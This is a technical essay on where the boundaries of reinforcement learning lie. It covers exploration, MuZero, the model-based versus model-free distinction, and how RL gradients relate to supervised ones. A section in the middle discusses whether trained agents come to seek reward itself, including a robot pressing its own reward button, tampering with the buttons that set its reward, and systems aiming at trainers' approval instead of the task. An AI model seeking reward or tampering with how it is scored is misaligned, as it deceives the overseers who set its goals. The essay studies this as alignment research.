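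One could defend condition C by reading "has to" as advice. A caller who settles for the first spot with a usable signal isn't exploring, but probably should be. Similarly, a game-playing program that always repeats its best-scoring move so far may get stuck with a mediocre one. Most people would call it a badly designed reinforcement learner rather than something else. On this reading, condition C describes what the task requires, whether or not the system does it. But this reading doesn't help with offline reinforcement learning, where the system can't follow the advice.

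Reinforcement learning on language models usually meets condition C in the ordinary sense, because it tries outputs of uncertain value. In training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, the developers sampled 16 answers to each question in a training step. This is a much more limited search than a program starting from random moves has to make. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* says that reinforcement learning on these models doesn't have to explore yet, because earlier training on text has already given them such a wide range of behaviour. But the essay uses "explore" in a more demanding sense, to mean finding behaviour that the model would hardly ever produce by itself.

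### Exploration under other names

A definition can also fail by including too much. Hyperparameter search, for example, meets all three conditions, but people seldom call it reinforcement learning. Before training a neural network, developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the network is. They usually train the network several times with different settings and keep the settings that work best. Some settings give better results than others, nobody knows beforehand which are best, and developers learn how good they are by trying them.

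In one set of experiments, Thinking Machines trained language models with a policy-gradient method and repeated the training at different learning rates to find the best one. It called the training reinforcement learning and the search over learning rates a sweep. The best rate for training small add-ons to a model was about ten times the best rate for training the whole model. The company has no adequate theory of why, so it couldn't have calculated this ratio in advance.

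A learning-rate sweep fits Barto and Dietterich's simplest form of reinforcement learning, which is finding the x that maximises an unknown reward R(x). They also require long-term memory, which would exclude a search whose results are thrown away, but developers often keep the results. Thinking Machines ran sweeps on 14 models and fitted a formula that predicts a good learning rate from a model's size and family, so that the next search can start closer to the best value. The researchers did the remembering here, which could be a reason to exclude these sweeps, but it wouldn't exclude a program that stored the results and chose the next setting itself.

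Offline learning can do without exploration when ground truth is missing, but active learning can involve exploration even when ground truth is available. Imagine a program that sorts medical scans and can request a specialist's label for any scan. It has to choose which scans to have labeled, and might pick those where its predictions are least certain, since those labels are likely to improve its accuracy most. The specialist gives the correct label, so the program fails condition B, and researchers classify active learning as supervised. Yet Barto and Dietterich name active learning as the exception to their rule that supervised learning involves no conflict between exploring and exploiting.

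### What a loose definition can settle

Byrnes calls the definition loose and says it describes a stereotypical core, so he can fairly reply that he never claimed to draw an exact boundary. Such a definition lists features that usually occur together, so an unusual case that lacks one of them doesn't refute it, just as penguins don't refute the generalization that birds fly.

Understood this way, the criterion explains why a program that learns chess by playing against itself seems so different from one that learns from labelled photographs, which the broad definition can't do. It can also explain why offline reinforcement learning has kept the name. Levine and colleagues note that one simple offline method is Q-learning without the collection of new data. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. The offline method has the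 same aim as a typical case and works in nearly the same way, although it doesn't explore.

But a definition by typical cases can't decide the borderline ones. If a regulator limited the use of reinforcement learning, it would have to decide whether the limit covered offline learning, in which a system is trained on old records of actions and rewards. Offline learning resembles the typical case in two respects out of three, so the regulator would have to say which respect matters, and that depends on what the limit is for. Offline learning should be exempt if the worry is that systems will try dangerous things during training, but it should probably be covered if the worry is that they will end up with policies that nobody demonstrated or approved.

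The looseness also limits what anyone can infer from the label. Reinforcement learners typically explore, but calling a system a reinforcement learner doesn't show that it explored, just as calling a system "supervised" doesn't show that it had no say in its training examples. Byrnes bases his safety argument, that such systems are harder to predict, on conditions B and C, so anyone applying it to a particular system has to check whether the system meets those conditions, whatever its developers call the training.

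## Whether model-based methods count as reinforcement learning

Byrnes listed his three conditions to defend counting model-based methods, which plan with a model of the environment, as reinforcement learning. Earlier in the 2024 thread, a commenter called porby had written that whenever "RL" does something interesting with rare, distant rewards, it relies heavily on other structure, such as a powerful model of the world. Byrnes asked whether the quotation marks meant that model-based systems like DeepMind's MuZero weren't really reinforcement learning. He had always considered such systems a central part of the field.

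John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answered that he considers model-based reinforcement learning "to be not RL at all". He claimed that everyone must either exclude model-based methods from reinforcement learning or define the term so broadly that it is basically useless.

Porby more or less took the second option, replying that MuZero is reinforcement learning but that the category is too broad to infer much about a system from its membership. Byrnes took neither option and counts both kinds of method as central examples of reinforcement learning. If Wentworth is right, a rule restricting reinforcement learning would either exempt some of the strongest game-playing programs or cover almost everything.

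### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero is a good test because it is undoubtedly model-based and its developers published the details. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned three board games and 57 Atari games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead using game rules that its programmers supplied. MuZero has no rules to look ahead with, so it learns a model to use instead.

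Its neural network has three parts:

- **Representation, h.** This turns recent board positions or screen images into a list of numbers called a hidden state, s.
- **Dynamics, g.** Given a hidden state and a possible action a, this predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state: (r, s′) = g(s, a).
- **Prediction, f.** Given a hidden state, this produces a policy p, which is a first guess at the good actions, and a value v, which is a forecast of the reward still to come: (p, v) = f(s).

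Before each move MuZero runs a tree search, which explores imagined continuations of the game one at a time. It runs 800 of these simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts from the current position and, at every branch, follows the action with the highest score. Leaving out a term that hardly matters in searches of this size, the score is

Q + 1.25 × P × √N_all / (1 + N).

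Q is the average value the search has found for the action so far, P is the probability the policy gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and N_all is the total number of tries across all actions at that branch.

Suppose N_all is 100. One move has a P of 0.5 and an average value of 0.55 after 60 tries, so it scores about 0.65. Another has a P of 0.2 and an average value of 0.50 after four tries, so it scores 1.00. The search follows the second move next because it has tried that move far fewer times. MuZero therefore explores inside its own model as well as in the real game.

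When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, g predicts what happens next and f evaluates the result. MuZero averages this evaluation into the Q of every action the simulation took. After the last simulation, MuZero counts how often the search tried each action from the current position, turns these counts into probabilities, called the search policy π, and draws its real move from π.

This random draw is how MuZero explores in the real game. In Atari, the developers reduced exploration during training by raising each count to the power 1/T and lowering T. If the search tried action A 40 times and action B 10 times, MuZero was four times as likely to choose A in the first half of training, when T was 1. It was 16 times as likely in the third quarter, when T was 0.5, and 256 times as likely in the last quarter, when T was 0.25.

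### Imitating a search that has no answer key

MuZero stores the games it plays and trains on stretches of them. For each stored position, the training procedure compares the network's predictions with what happened there and over the next five steps, and minimises

the sum over k = 0 to 5 of [ error(r, u) + error(v, z) + error(p, π) ],

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here u is the reward that the game really gave. In board games z is the final result, while in Atari it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. The last term trains the policy to imitate the search. Looking ahead usually improves on a first guess, so the policy gets better by copying the search, and a better policy then directs the next search towards more promising moves.

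All three terms measure distance from a target, as in supervised learning. This is probably the best case for Wentworth's first option. On this view, a model-based system consists of supervised learning plus a planning algorithm, and the term "reinforcement learning" doesn't describe any additional part.

This view fits only some of the targets. The reward and the final result are facts, so learning to predict them is supervised. But π is only the program's own estimate, revised by search, of which move to play. Early in training, when the model and the values are poor, imitating the search can mean imitating bad moves. Nobody compares the moves with a list of correct ones. The only outside check on them is the score of the game, and MuZero has to play the game to get it. So MuZero as a whole meets conditions A, B and C, although it learns by fitting targets.

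MuZero's model is also hard to separate from the reward. Many earlier model-based programs learned to predict the whole screen, which a network could learn to do from recordings without any score. MuZero's hidden state only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies. It doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

The model makes a large difference to performance. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and it beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free program, on 42 of the 57 Atari games. These programs differ in many ways, so Schrittwieser and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on the game Ms. Pac-Man. They kept the network size and amount of training the same, but replaced MuZero's training objective with model-free Q-learning and removed the search. This version learned more slowly and ended with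 a much lower score.

However, in another experiment by Schrittwieser and colleagues, the fully trained MuZero still played Atari well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to taking its action straight from the policy. They suggest that by then the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. This makes "model-based" harder to apply, because a copy of MuZero used this way was trained with a model but picks its actions much as a model-free program does.

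### Where model-free learning ends

Wentworth's first option needs a clear line between model-based and model-free methods, and specialists have had trouble drawing one. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) call the distinction "not fully unambiguous". They define a model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state, and planning as any use of extra computation, without extra data, to improve predictions or behaviour.

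These definitions make it hard to classify DQN, the DeepMind program that made model-free learning on Atari famous. DQN stores its past experiences in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Looking up a state and action in the buffer gives the reward and next state that followed. In a world without chance events, this is as good as a perfect model for anything the program has already tried. Training again on old experiences also counts as planning, because it uses computation without new data. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that DQN fits their general template for model-based algorithms, if one stretches the word "model" to cover the buffer.

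They also argue that an imperfect model shouldn't beat a replay buffer if the program uses the model only to imagine what follows from states it has already visited, since the buffer records what really followed. On Atari, a version of DQN with replay outscored a recent model-based program while using less experience and less computation. But a buffer has no data on states that aren't in it, so a program can't use one to look ahead from a chess position that has never occurred before, as MuZero can with its model.

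Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also say that it is difficult to define precisely what makes an algorithm model-free. They discuss a 2019 proposal by Sun and colleagues, under which a model-free algorithm has access to a state only through the possible values of the actions available there. If two states have the same action values in every environment under consideration, the algorithm can't distinguish them. A model-based algorithm can, and the difference between the states may hold useful information about how the environment works.

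A small experiment by Young and colleagues shows what a learned model adds to replay. They used mazes of nine cells with the goal in one corner. All the programs learned from a fixed set of data that included every possible move in every maze with one wall. The test was on mazes with two walls, and the researchers varied how much data from these mazes the programs received:

| Data from the two-wall mazes | Replay only | Model imagining 1 step | Model imagining 10 steps |
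|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Only moves along the path to the goal | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Only moves from the cell furthest from the goal | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| None | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A program failed if most of its 30 training runs chose a wrong move at the same cell. When the data came only from the path, the replay program had no examples of what the other moves did in a two-wall maze, and it wrongly applied what it had learned in the one-wall mazes. The learned model had learned that walls block movement in general, so it could predict what the missing moves would do. Starting from a single distant cell, a model that simulated ten steps could find the whole route.

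A program that uses a replay buffer can behave identically to one that uses a learned model, or very differently, depending on how far the programs have to go beyond their experience. The boundary between the two methods is therefore a matter of degree.

Some of the disagreement is only about words. In another forum discussion, about whether the human brain is a model-based learner, one participant used "model-based" only for systems that explicitly simulate the future with their model. The other used it more broadly. He agreed that the methods in self-described model-based papers commonly, perhaps always, simulate the future one time step at a time, but he thought this reflected groupthink among researchers rather than the meaning of the term. For example, someone deciding whether to move abroad thinks about jobs and friends without imagining each footstep to the airport. This is model-based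 in the broader sense but might not be in the narrower one.

A network can also develop a model that nobody designed. Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, contains a representation of the board. A participant in a related discussion pointed this out and complained that people still call such systems "model-free".

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The line between the two kinds of method may be blurred, but it matters for a well-known argument about how reinforcement learners behave. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues against the common assumption that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner will want reward. Turner, whose doctorate was on the theory of reinforcement learning, says he once believed this too.

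He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. His argument that training is unlikely to produce such a system starts from the fact that reward, in a policy-gradient method, only scales the updates to the network. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". This process doesn't require the agent to represent the reward or care about it.

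Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does and could press it itself, but its training has strengthened computations about rubbish, not buttons. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

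Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Training also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only when rubbish goes into the bin, selecting for reward also selects for tidying up.

Christiano doubted that this would last. A system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he expects training to favour systems that aim at reward. Byrnes replied that a system might come to like completing the task while that was still what got rewarded, and then deliberately avoid the experiences that would change it. Christiano thought incomplete exploration would have this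 effect only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Human trainers, for example, sometimes reward work that only looks good, so a system that aimed at their approval would often get slightly more reward than one that aimed at the task.

Model-based systems raise a more direct objection. Turner's argument is about what reward does to a policy during training, but a planner can also predict reward and choose actions because of the prediction. MuZero does exactly this. Its search values an imagined sequence of n actions at

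r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv,

where each r is a predicted reward, γ is a discount factor and v is the predicted value of the final state. The developers didn't have to wait for training to produce a computation that seeks predicted reward, because they wrote one into the program.

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the post addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting". The original had already allowed one exception, a theoretical agent called AIXI that explicitly maximises reward, though he considers it irrelevant to real systems. He has since maintained that the post analysed only the model-free case but that its lesson applies more widely. In his view, even AlphaZero as a whole does not optimise for reward, because its search depends so heavily on a learned evaluation of positions. That evaluation might track something that correlated with reward in training, such as capturing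 pieces.

The pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed. With enough search, AlphaZero's tree reaches real endings of the game, where the rules determine who has won. The search then corrects any mistaken bias toward capturing pieces, because it finds the positions in which capturing loses. Gwern regards the network as merely a store of results that the search could have computed without it.

Gwern is right about AlphaZero in the limit of unlimited search, but his argument doesn't apply to MuZero. AlphaZero's search stops at the end of a game and uses the true result. MuZero's search uses the network's predicted value everywhere instead, and can even continue past the point where the real game would have ended. More search therefore brings MuZero closer to maximising its own predictions, which match the real reward only where the model is accurate. On Atari, its scores stopped improving at around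 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that model errors were the reason.

A planner like MuZero is therefore designed to choose actions that it predicts will lead to reward. Whether this makes it a reward optimizer in Turner's sense depends on what its model predicts when an action would earn reward without accomplishing the task. If every reward in training came from putting rubbish in the bin, the model might or might not predict reward for pressing the button that delivers it.

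Charlie Steiner, commenting on Turner's post, proposed an experiment to distinguish model-free from model-based agents. An agent does a simple task near its starting point in a grid. Elsewhere in the grid, an automatic system then sets a row of buttons, and their final pattern determines the reward. The pattern reflects success at the task 99% of the time and is random otherwise. Steiner expected that if random tampering with the buttons usually led to a very bad reward, model-free agents would almost never learn to manipulate them, but a sizeable fraction of model-based agents would. Turner said that these predictions sounded somewhat like ones he would make. His own point was that an agent that hadn't come across the buttons early in training wouldn't want to press them later.

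Other critics thought the conclusion was too general. Byrnes, citing nostalgebraist's view of the term, was reluctant to say anything about "RL agents in general" because they are too diverse. He would have weakened Turner's claim that agents will not come to value reward above all to say that they will not necessarily do so. Seth Herd, answering the LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, argued that people make their important decisions in a model-based way, and that more capable planners will pursue reward more accurately than people do. He admitted that this rests on theory and that some systems won't optimise for reward. He also called "model-based" a vague term for anything more complex than simple reinforcement learning.

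When Turner wrote the post, he was imagining agents that begin training knowing nothing about reward. He later accepted that a language model has already learned about reward from text, so even a model-free method could strengthen thoughts about reward that are there from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

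### Escaping the dilemma

The explore-exploit criterion is an alternative to Wentworth's two options. It includes MuZero but not image classifiers or base language models, so a definition of reinforcement learning can include model-based methods without including nearly everything.

Model-based methods would also be hard to exclude consistently. If having a model disqualified a system, we would have to decide whether a replay buffer is a model, and counting it as one would disqualify DQN. There is a stronger case for excluding planners that learn nothing from experience, such as A*, but the explore-exploit criterion already excludes them.

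Wentworth's complaint is stronger as a point about prediction. Reinforcement learning includes both MuZero and simple policy-gradient learners, so the label alone doesn't show whether a system chooses actions by predicting reward. Restricting the label to model-free methods would make it more informative on this question, but the narrower label would be a poor basis for a safety rule. A developer who promised to avoid reinforcement learning in that sense could still build planners that search for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and these are the systems that Turner's critics most expect to pursue reward for its own sake.

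## Whether classifiers and base language models can be described as reinforcement learning

Byrnes's criterion excludes image classifiers and base language models. But Barto's conversion turns any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task, and the formulas for the two kinds of training look very similar. If the conversion preserved everything that matters about the task, Byrnes's criterion would be arbitrary, and Wentworth would be right that a definition that includes MuZero also includes nearly everything else.

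### The two updates

Suppose a policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Let τ stand for everything that happens in one episode: the first situation s₀, the action a₀, the next situation s₁ and so on. The developer wants to increase the expected total reward,

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ),

where the sum covers all possible episodes, R(τ) is an episode's total reward and p(τ) is its probability under the current policy. To improve the policy, the developer needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which changing θ increases J fastest. But p(τ) depends partly on how the environment responds to actions, and the developer usually has no formula for that.

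Ronald Williams published a way round this problem in 1992 and called it REINFORCE. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. For any probability p that depends on θ, ∇p = p∇log p. Substituting this into the gradient of J gives Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ). This is an average over episodes, so the developer can estimate it by running the policy many times.
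2. The probability of an episode is a product. It multiplies the probability of the first situation by the probabilities of all the actions and all the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum.
3. The first situation and the environment's responses don't depend on θ. Their terms have a gradient of zero and drop out.

This leaves

∇J = the average of R(τ) × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

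where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ. The developer can now estimate the policy gradient without knowing how the environment works.

Supervised learning uses the right answer y* for each input x and follows the gradient ∇log π(y* | x). It can share most of its code with REINFORCE. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the REINFORCE loss for each action as −log π(a | s) times the sum of the rewards from that step on. Replacing the sampled action with the right answer and dropping the rewards gives the usual loss for training a classifier.

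### A classifier as a one-step task

To recast classification as reinforcement learning, let the situation be a photograph and the action a guess at its label. The reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for any other, and the episode then ends. If the network gives the right label a probability of p, the expected reward is also p, so REINFORCE follows ∇p on average. Supervised learning follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, log p:

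∇log p = (1/p) ∇p.

For a single photograph, the two gradients point in the same direction, but the supervised one is 1/p times as long.

Most classifiers give each label a score z and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^z for each label by the sum of e^z over all the labels. If p is the probability of the right label, increasing that label's score raises p at a rate of p(1 − p) and log p at a rate of 1 − p.

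| Probability of the right label, p | Slope of p | Slope of log p | Average number of guesses before the first reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

At p = 0.01, a correct guess gives the same update as supervised learning, with a slope of 0.99. Only one guess in 100 is correct, and the others receive no reward and so produce no update, which makes the average slope 0.0099.

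The developer can't make up for this by multiplying the learning rate by 100, because a training set contains both easy and hard photographs. Supervised learning multiplies ∇p by 100 for a photograph at p = 0.01 and by 2 for one at p = 0.5, while REINFORCE multiplies it by 1 for both. A larger learning rate would scale both updates equally, so the hard photograph's share of the total would stay the same.

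A developer who has the label could also calculate p and ∇p exactly and train the classifier to maximise its expected reward without having it guess. This would still be reinforcement learning under Christiano's definition, but not under the explore-exploit criterion.

### Next-word prediction as a series of guesses

For a base language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is a guess at the next word. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the real text. The training procedure then adds the real word regardless of the guess, so no guess affects a later situation, and a passage of 1,000 words is 1,000 one-step tasks.

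This differs from how developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the standard formula, in which the model writes a whole response, each word depends on the words it has already written, and one reward multiplies the gradients for all of them. If a base model gave each word of a 20-word passage a probability of 0.5 and were rewarded only for reproducing the passage exactly, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. If it were rewarded for each word separately, it would be right half the time. In supervised learning, it makes no difference whether the passage is scored whole or word by word, because the logarithm of the passage's probability is the sum of the logarithms of the words' probabilities.

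Maximising the expected reward would also produce a different model from maximising the log-likelihood. Suppose that "She ordered a cup of" continues with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%. A model that guesses in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, but one that always guesses "tea" is right 60% of the time, so REINFORCE pushes the model towards always guessing "tea". The log-likelihood is highest when the model's probabilities match the true 60% and 40%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in general, the expected supervised loss is lowest at the true probabilities.

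Choosing different fixed rewards for "tea" and "coffee" would not solve this, for the same reason that no reward could make the foraging animal's coin toss the best policy.

Barto's conversion avoids the problem by treating the whole forecast, such as "60% tea, 40% coffee", as the action. The reward can then be the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the word that came next. This makes the expected reward equal to the log-likelihood, so the conversion works for base models too. But once the training procedure has the next word, it can calculate the reward for every possible forecast, even those the model never made, so exploring would add no information.

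### Moving reinforcement learning towards likelihood

The conversion can also go the other way. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* starts from tasks with pass-or-fail rewards and asks how to train on the log-likelihood of success, even though the system can learn only by trying. It uses a quantity called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

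A standard series for the logarithm then gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The first term is ∇p, because pass@1 is p. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore keeps the first term of the supervised gradient and drops the rest, which matter most when success is rare. Keeping T terms multiplies ∇p by

(1 − (1 − p)^T) / p.

At p = 0.01, this is 1 for one term, about 15 for 16 terms, 63 for 100 terms and almost 100 for 1,024 terms.

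The researchers' method, MaxRL, approximates the longer series with a small change to REINFORCE. Suppose the system makes N attempts at a problem and K of them succeed. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the successful attempts and divides by N, while MaxRL divides by K. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the MaxRL update is 100 times as large as the REINFORCE update. If none succeeds, there is no update.

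Dividing by K works because the average gradient over successful attempts is exactly ∇log p. MaxRL departs from this only when all N attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. The researchers prove that its average update equals the series cut off after N terms. The version they ran also subtracts a baseline to reduce noise, which shortens the series to N − 1 terms. More attempts give REINFORCE a more precise estimate of the same gradient, but they bring MaxRL's objective closer to the supervised one.

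The researchers tested this on ImageNet photographs, where they could compare the results with supervised training. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, from scratch, with a reward of 1 for guessing the right label. The untrained network gave the right label a probability of about 0.001, and after 1,500 steps of REINFORCE that probability was still below 0.003 on the images they examined. MaxRL came close to supervised training once it made at least 1,024 guesses per image.

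MaxRL received the same kind of right-or-wrong feedback as REINFORCE, so a lack of information can't fully explain why REINFORCE failed. It probably failed because its updates were too small. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.1 for every method and tried rates up to 1.0, but a tenfold increase could not have offset an initial difference in update size of about 1,000 times. They also warn that the failure may be specific to training from scratch.

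MaxRL needed many guesses to succeed. It made 1,024 guesses per image on each of 20 passes through the training data, or about 20,000 per image, while supervised training needs none. Even with 1,024 guesses, the untrained network had only about a 64% chance of finding the right label for an image at least once. A developer who already has the labels would gain nothing by training this way.

The method is more useful when there is no single right output to copy. In one experiment, small networks learned to solve mazes, many of which could have more than one valid route. After brief supervised training and 20,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the network trained with MaxRL solved 84.4% of new mazes on the first attempt. A network trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method widely used for language models, solved 39.6%. With 256 attempts per maze, they solved 94.3% and 43.0%.

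The researchers also trained two language models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Training used the final answers but not the reasoning behind them. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four tests. With a perfect checker to pick out correct solutions, models trained with MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than those trained with GRPO to get the same result.

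Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, replaces the factor 1/p with p^(−γ), where the developer chooses γ. A larger γ gives harder problems more weight. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and setting it to 1 gives maximum likelihood. At p = 0.01, a γ of 0.5 multiplies ∇p by 10. Zheng argues that the best value depends on how the developer will measure success, how easily each problem's success rate can change and how noisy the estimates are. In his analysis, maximum likelihood is a useful reference point but not always the best choice.

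Adjusting Zheng's γ can smoothly change the reinforcement learning objective into the supervised one, so the objective provides no natural boundary between the two kinds of learning. But at every value of γ, the system still has to produce outputs and then receive scores for them.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it to reproduce expert answers, which they call supervised fine-tuning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite this method as a policy gradient. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y for question x, and let y* be the expert's answer. Then

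∇log π(y* | x) = the average, over answers y that the model samples, of [ 1(y = y*) / π(y | x) ] × ∇log π(y | x).

Here 1(y = y*) is 1 if the sampled answer matches the expert's exactly and 0 otherwise, so only the matching answer contributes to the average. The model samples that answer with probability π(y* | x), which cancels the division by π(y* | x) and leaves the supervised gradient.

The equation exactly describes supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for copying the expert, weighted by 1/π, where π is the probability the model assigns to the expert's answer. If that probability is 0.01, the model would receive a weighted reward of 100 once in every 100 samples on average. In practice, nobody draws these samples, because the expert's answer is already in the data. Wu and colleagues say the rewriting is only "a theoretical lens".

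The weighted reward is also odd because it changes as the model learns, even though the question and answer stay the same. As the probability of the answer rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the weighted reward for giving it falls from 100 to 2. A base model can learn the 60% and 40% split between "tea" and "coffee" only because the reward's weights change in this way.

Wu and colleagues blame the 1/π weight for supervised fine-tuning's tendency to generalise poorly. They say it makes updates too large when the model assigns the expert's answer a low probability. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, make the same argument and warn of exploding gradients. They also object that the implicit reward is given for only one path to the answer.

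The claim about exploding gradients needs qualifying, because the weight of 1/p multiplies ∇p, which is also small when p is small. With a softmax output, the slope on the right word's score is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. If a training procedure sampled answers and weighted the rare matches by 1/p, its updates would vary wildly, but supervised fine-tuning doesn't do that. The objection is still right that unlikely words have much more influence than likely ones. The slope is 0.99 for a word with a probability of 0.01, and 0.01 for a word with a probability of 0.99.

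Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss for each word by the probability the model currently assigns to that word. Since p∇log p = ∇p, this turns the supervised update into the gradient of the expected reward for guessing the word. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 15.9% on five tests before fine-tuning. After training on 100,000 worked solutions, it averaged 18.0% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

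The size of the benefit is uncertain. On problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, Wu and colleagues found that Dynamic Fine-Tuning beat the ordinary method by about 19 percentage points with this model. Gan and colleagues found a gap of about 5 points, in tests where the untrained model scored much higher than it had in Wu's.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning removes the 1/p factor and MaxRL puts it back, yet researchers report improvements from both. One possible reason is that p measures different things in the two methods. In MaxRL, p is the model's chance of solving a problem by any route, so a low value means that the problem is hard for the model. In Dynamic Fine-Tuning, p is the probability the model gives to one word in somebody else's solution, so a low value may only mean that the model would have phrased a good solution differently.

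The two methods also show that the choice of objective is separate from the choice of where the outputs come from:

| | Follows the gradient of p | Follows the gradient of log p |
|---|---|---|
| The training procedure supplies the right output | Dynamic Fine-Tuning | Ordinary supervised learning |
| The system tries outputs and receives scores | REINFORCE | MaxRL, with enough attempts |

Under the explore-exploit criterion, only the methods in the bottom row are reinforcement learning. Classifying the methods by their gradients would group them by column, putting Dynamic Fine-Tuning with REINFORCE even though Dynamic Fine-Tuning only copies answers.

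### When exploring is harder than predicting

*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) proves that, even with a good method for prediction, some reinforcement learning problems still take a lot of extra computation to solve, provided that a certain problem from cryptography is as hard as experts believe. Under that assumption, reinforcement learning is not just supervised learning in different notation.

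In a block MDP, a small number of hidden states produce complicated observations. For example, a robot might be in one of ten rooms but see only camera images. Each image can come from only one room, but the robot isn't told which images belong to which rooms.

They compare two tasks. In the prediction task, the learner receives observations whose labels depend only on the hidden state, and has to predict the labels of new observations. In the exploration task, the learner gets no labels or rewards and has to find a set of policies that between them reach every hidden state about as often as possible.

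The proof relies on the problem of learning parities with noise. Somebody secretly chooses some positions in a string of bits, and the solver has to find them using many random strings. For each string, the solver is told whether the number of 1s in the secret positions is odd or even, but the answer is wrong with probability ½ − δ. The cryptographic assumption is roughly that, as δ shrinks, the computing time needed grows faster than any power of 1/δ.

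A simplified version of the construction shows why exploration is harder. The hidden state is a bit, 0 or 1, and each episode has two steps. Each observation contains a random string and a noisy reply from the puzzle, which is reversed if the hidden bit is 1. It also contains an encrypted copy of the bit, so the observation determines the state in principle. Action 0 leaves the bit alone and action 1 flips it. To reach state 0 reliably, the learner has to work out the bit's initial value from the first observation.

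In the prediction task, a label reveals the hidden bit, so the learner can undo the reversal and is left with an ordinary puzzle whose replies are wrong with probability ½ − δ. In the exploration task, the learner can only compare the two observations from an episode. It knows which action it took, so it can cancel out the hidden bit, but this combines two noisy replies into one that is wrong with probability ½ − 2δ². If δ is 0.01, the error rate is 49% with the label and 49.98% without it. Under the assumption, that small difference makes the puzzle much harder to solve.

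This simplified version shows only that near-perfect exploration is hard, because random actions already explore a two-step world fairly well. The full proof uses longer episodes, in which random actions explore badly. It shows that for any constant C, there is a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes longer than prediction by a factor of at least

(H × A × S × log |Φ|)^C,

where H is the number of steps, A the number of actions, S the number of hidden states and |Φ| the number of candidate rules connecting observations to states. The prediction task has one restriction, which is that its data must be of a kind that some policy in one of these environments could have produced.

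That theorem concerns exploration without rewards, but Golowich and colleagues also prove a result for ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards, using a different cryptographic assumption. They construct environments in which no efficient algorithm can find a good policy, even if it has a program that solves any prediction problem of this kind. Prediction is hard in these environments too, but the main obstacle is that the learner can't work out which labels to have the program predict.

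Neither theorem applies to every reinforcement learning problem. Golowich and colleagues list three cases in block MDPs that a good prediction method does solve efficiently:

- tasks with only one step, which are computationally equivalent to prediction
- offline learning from a record that already covers the environment well
- environments in which actions have no random effects on the hidden state.

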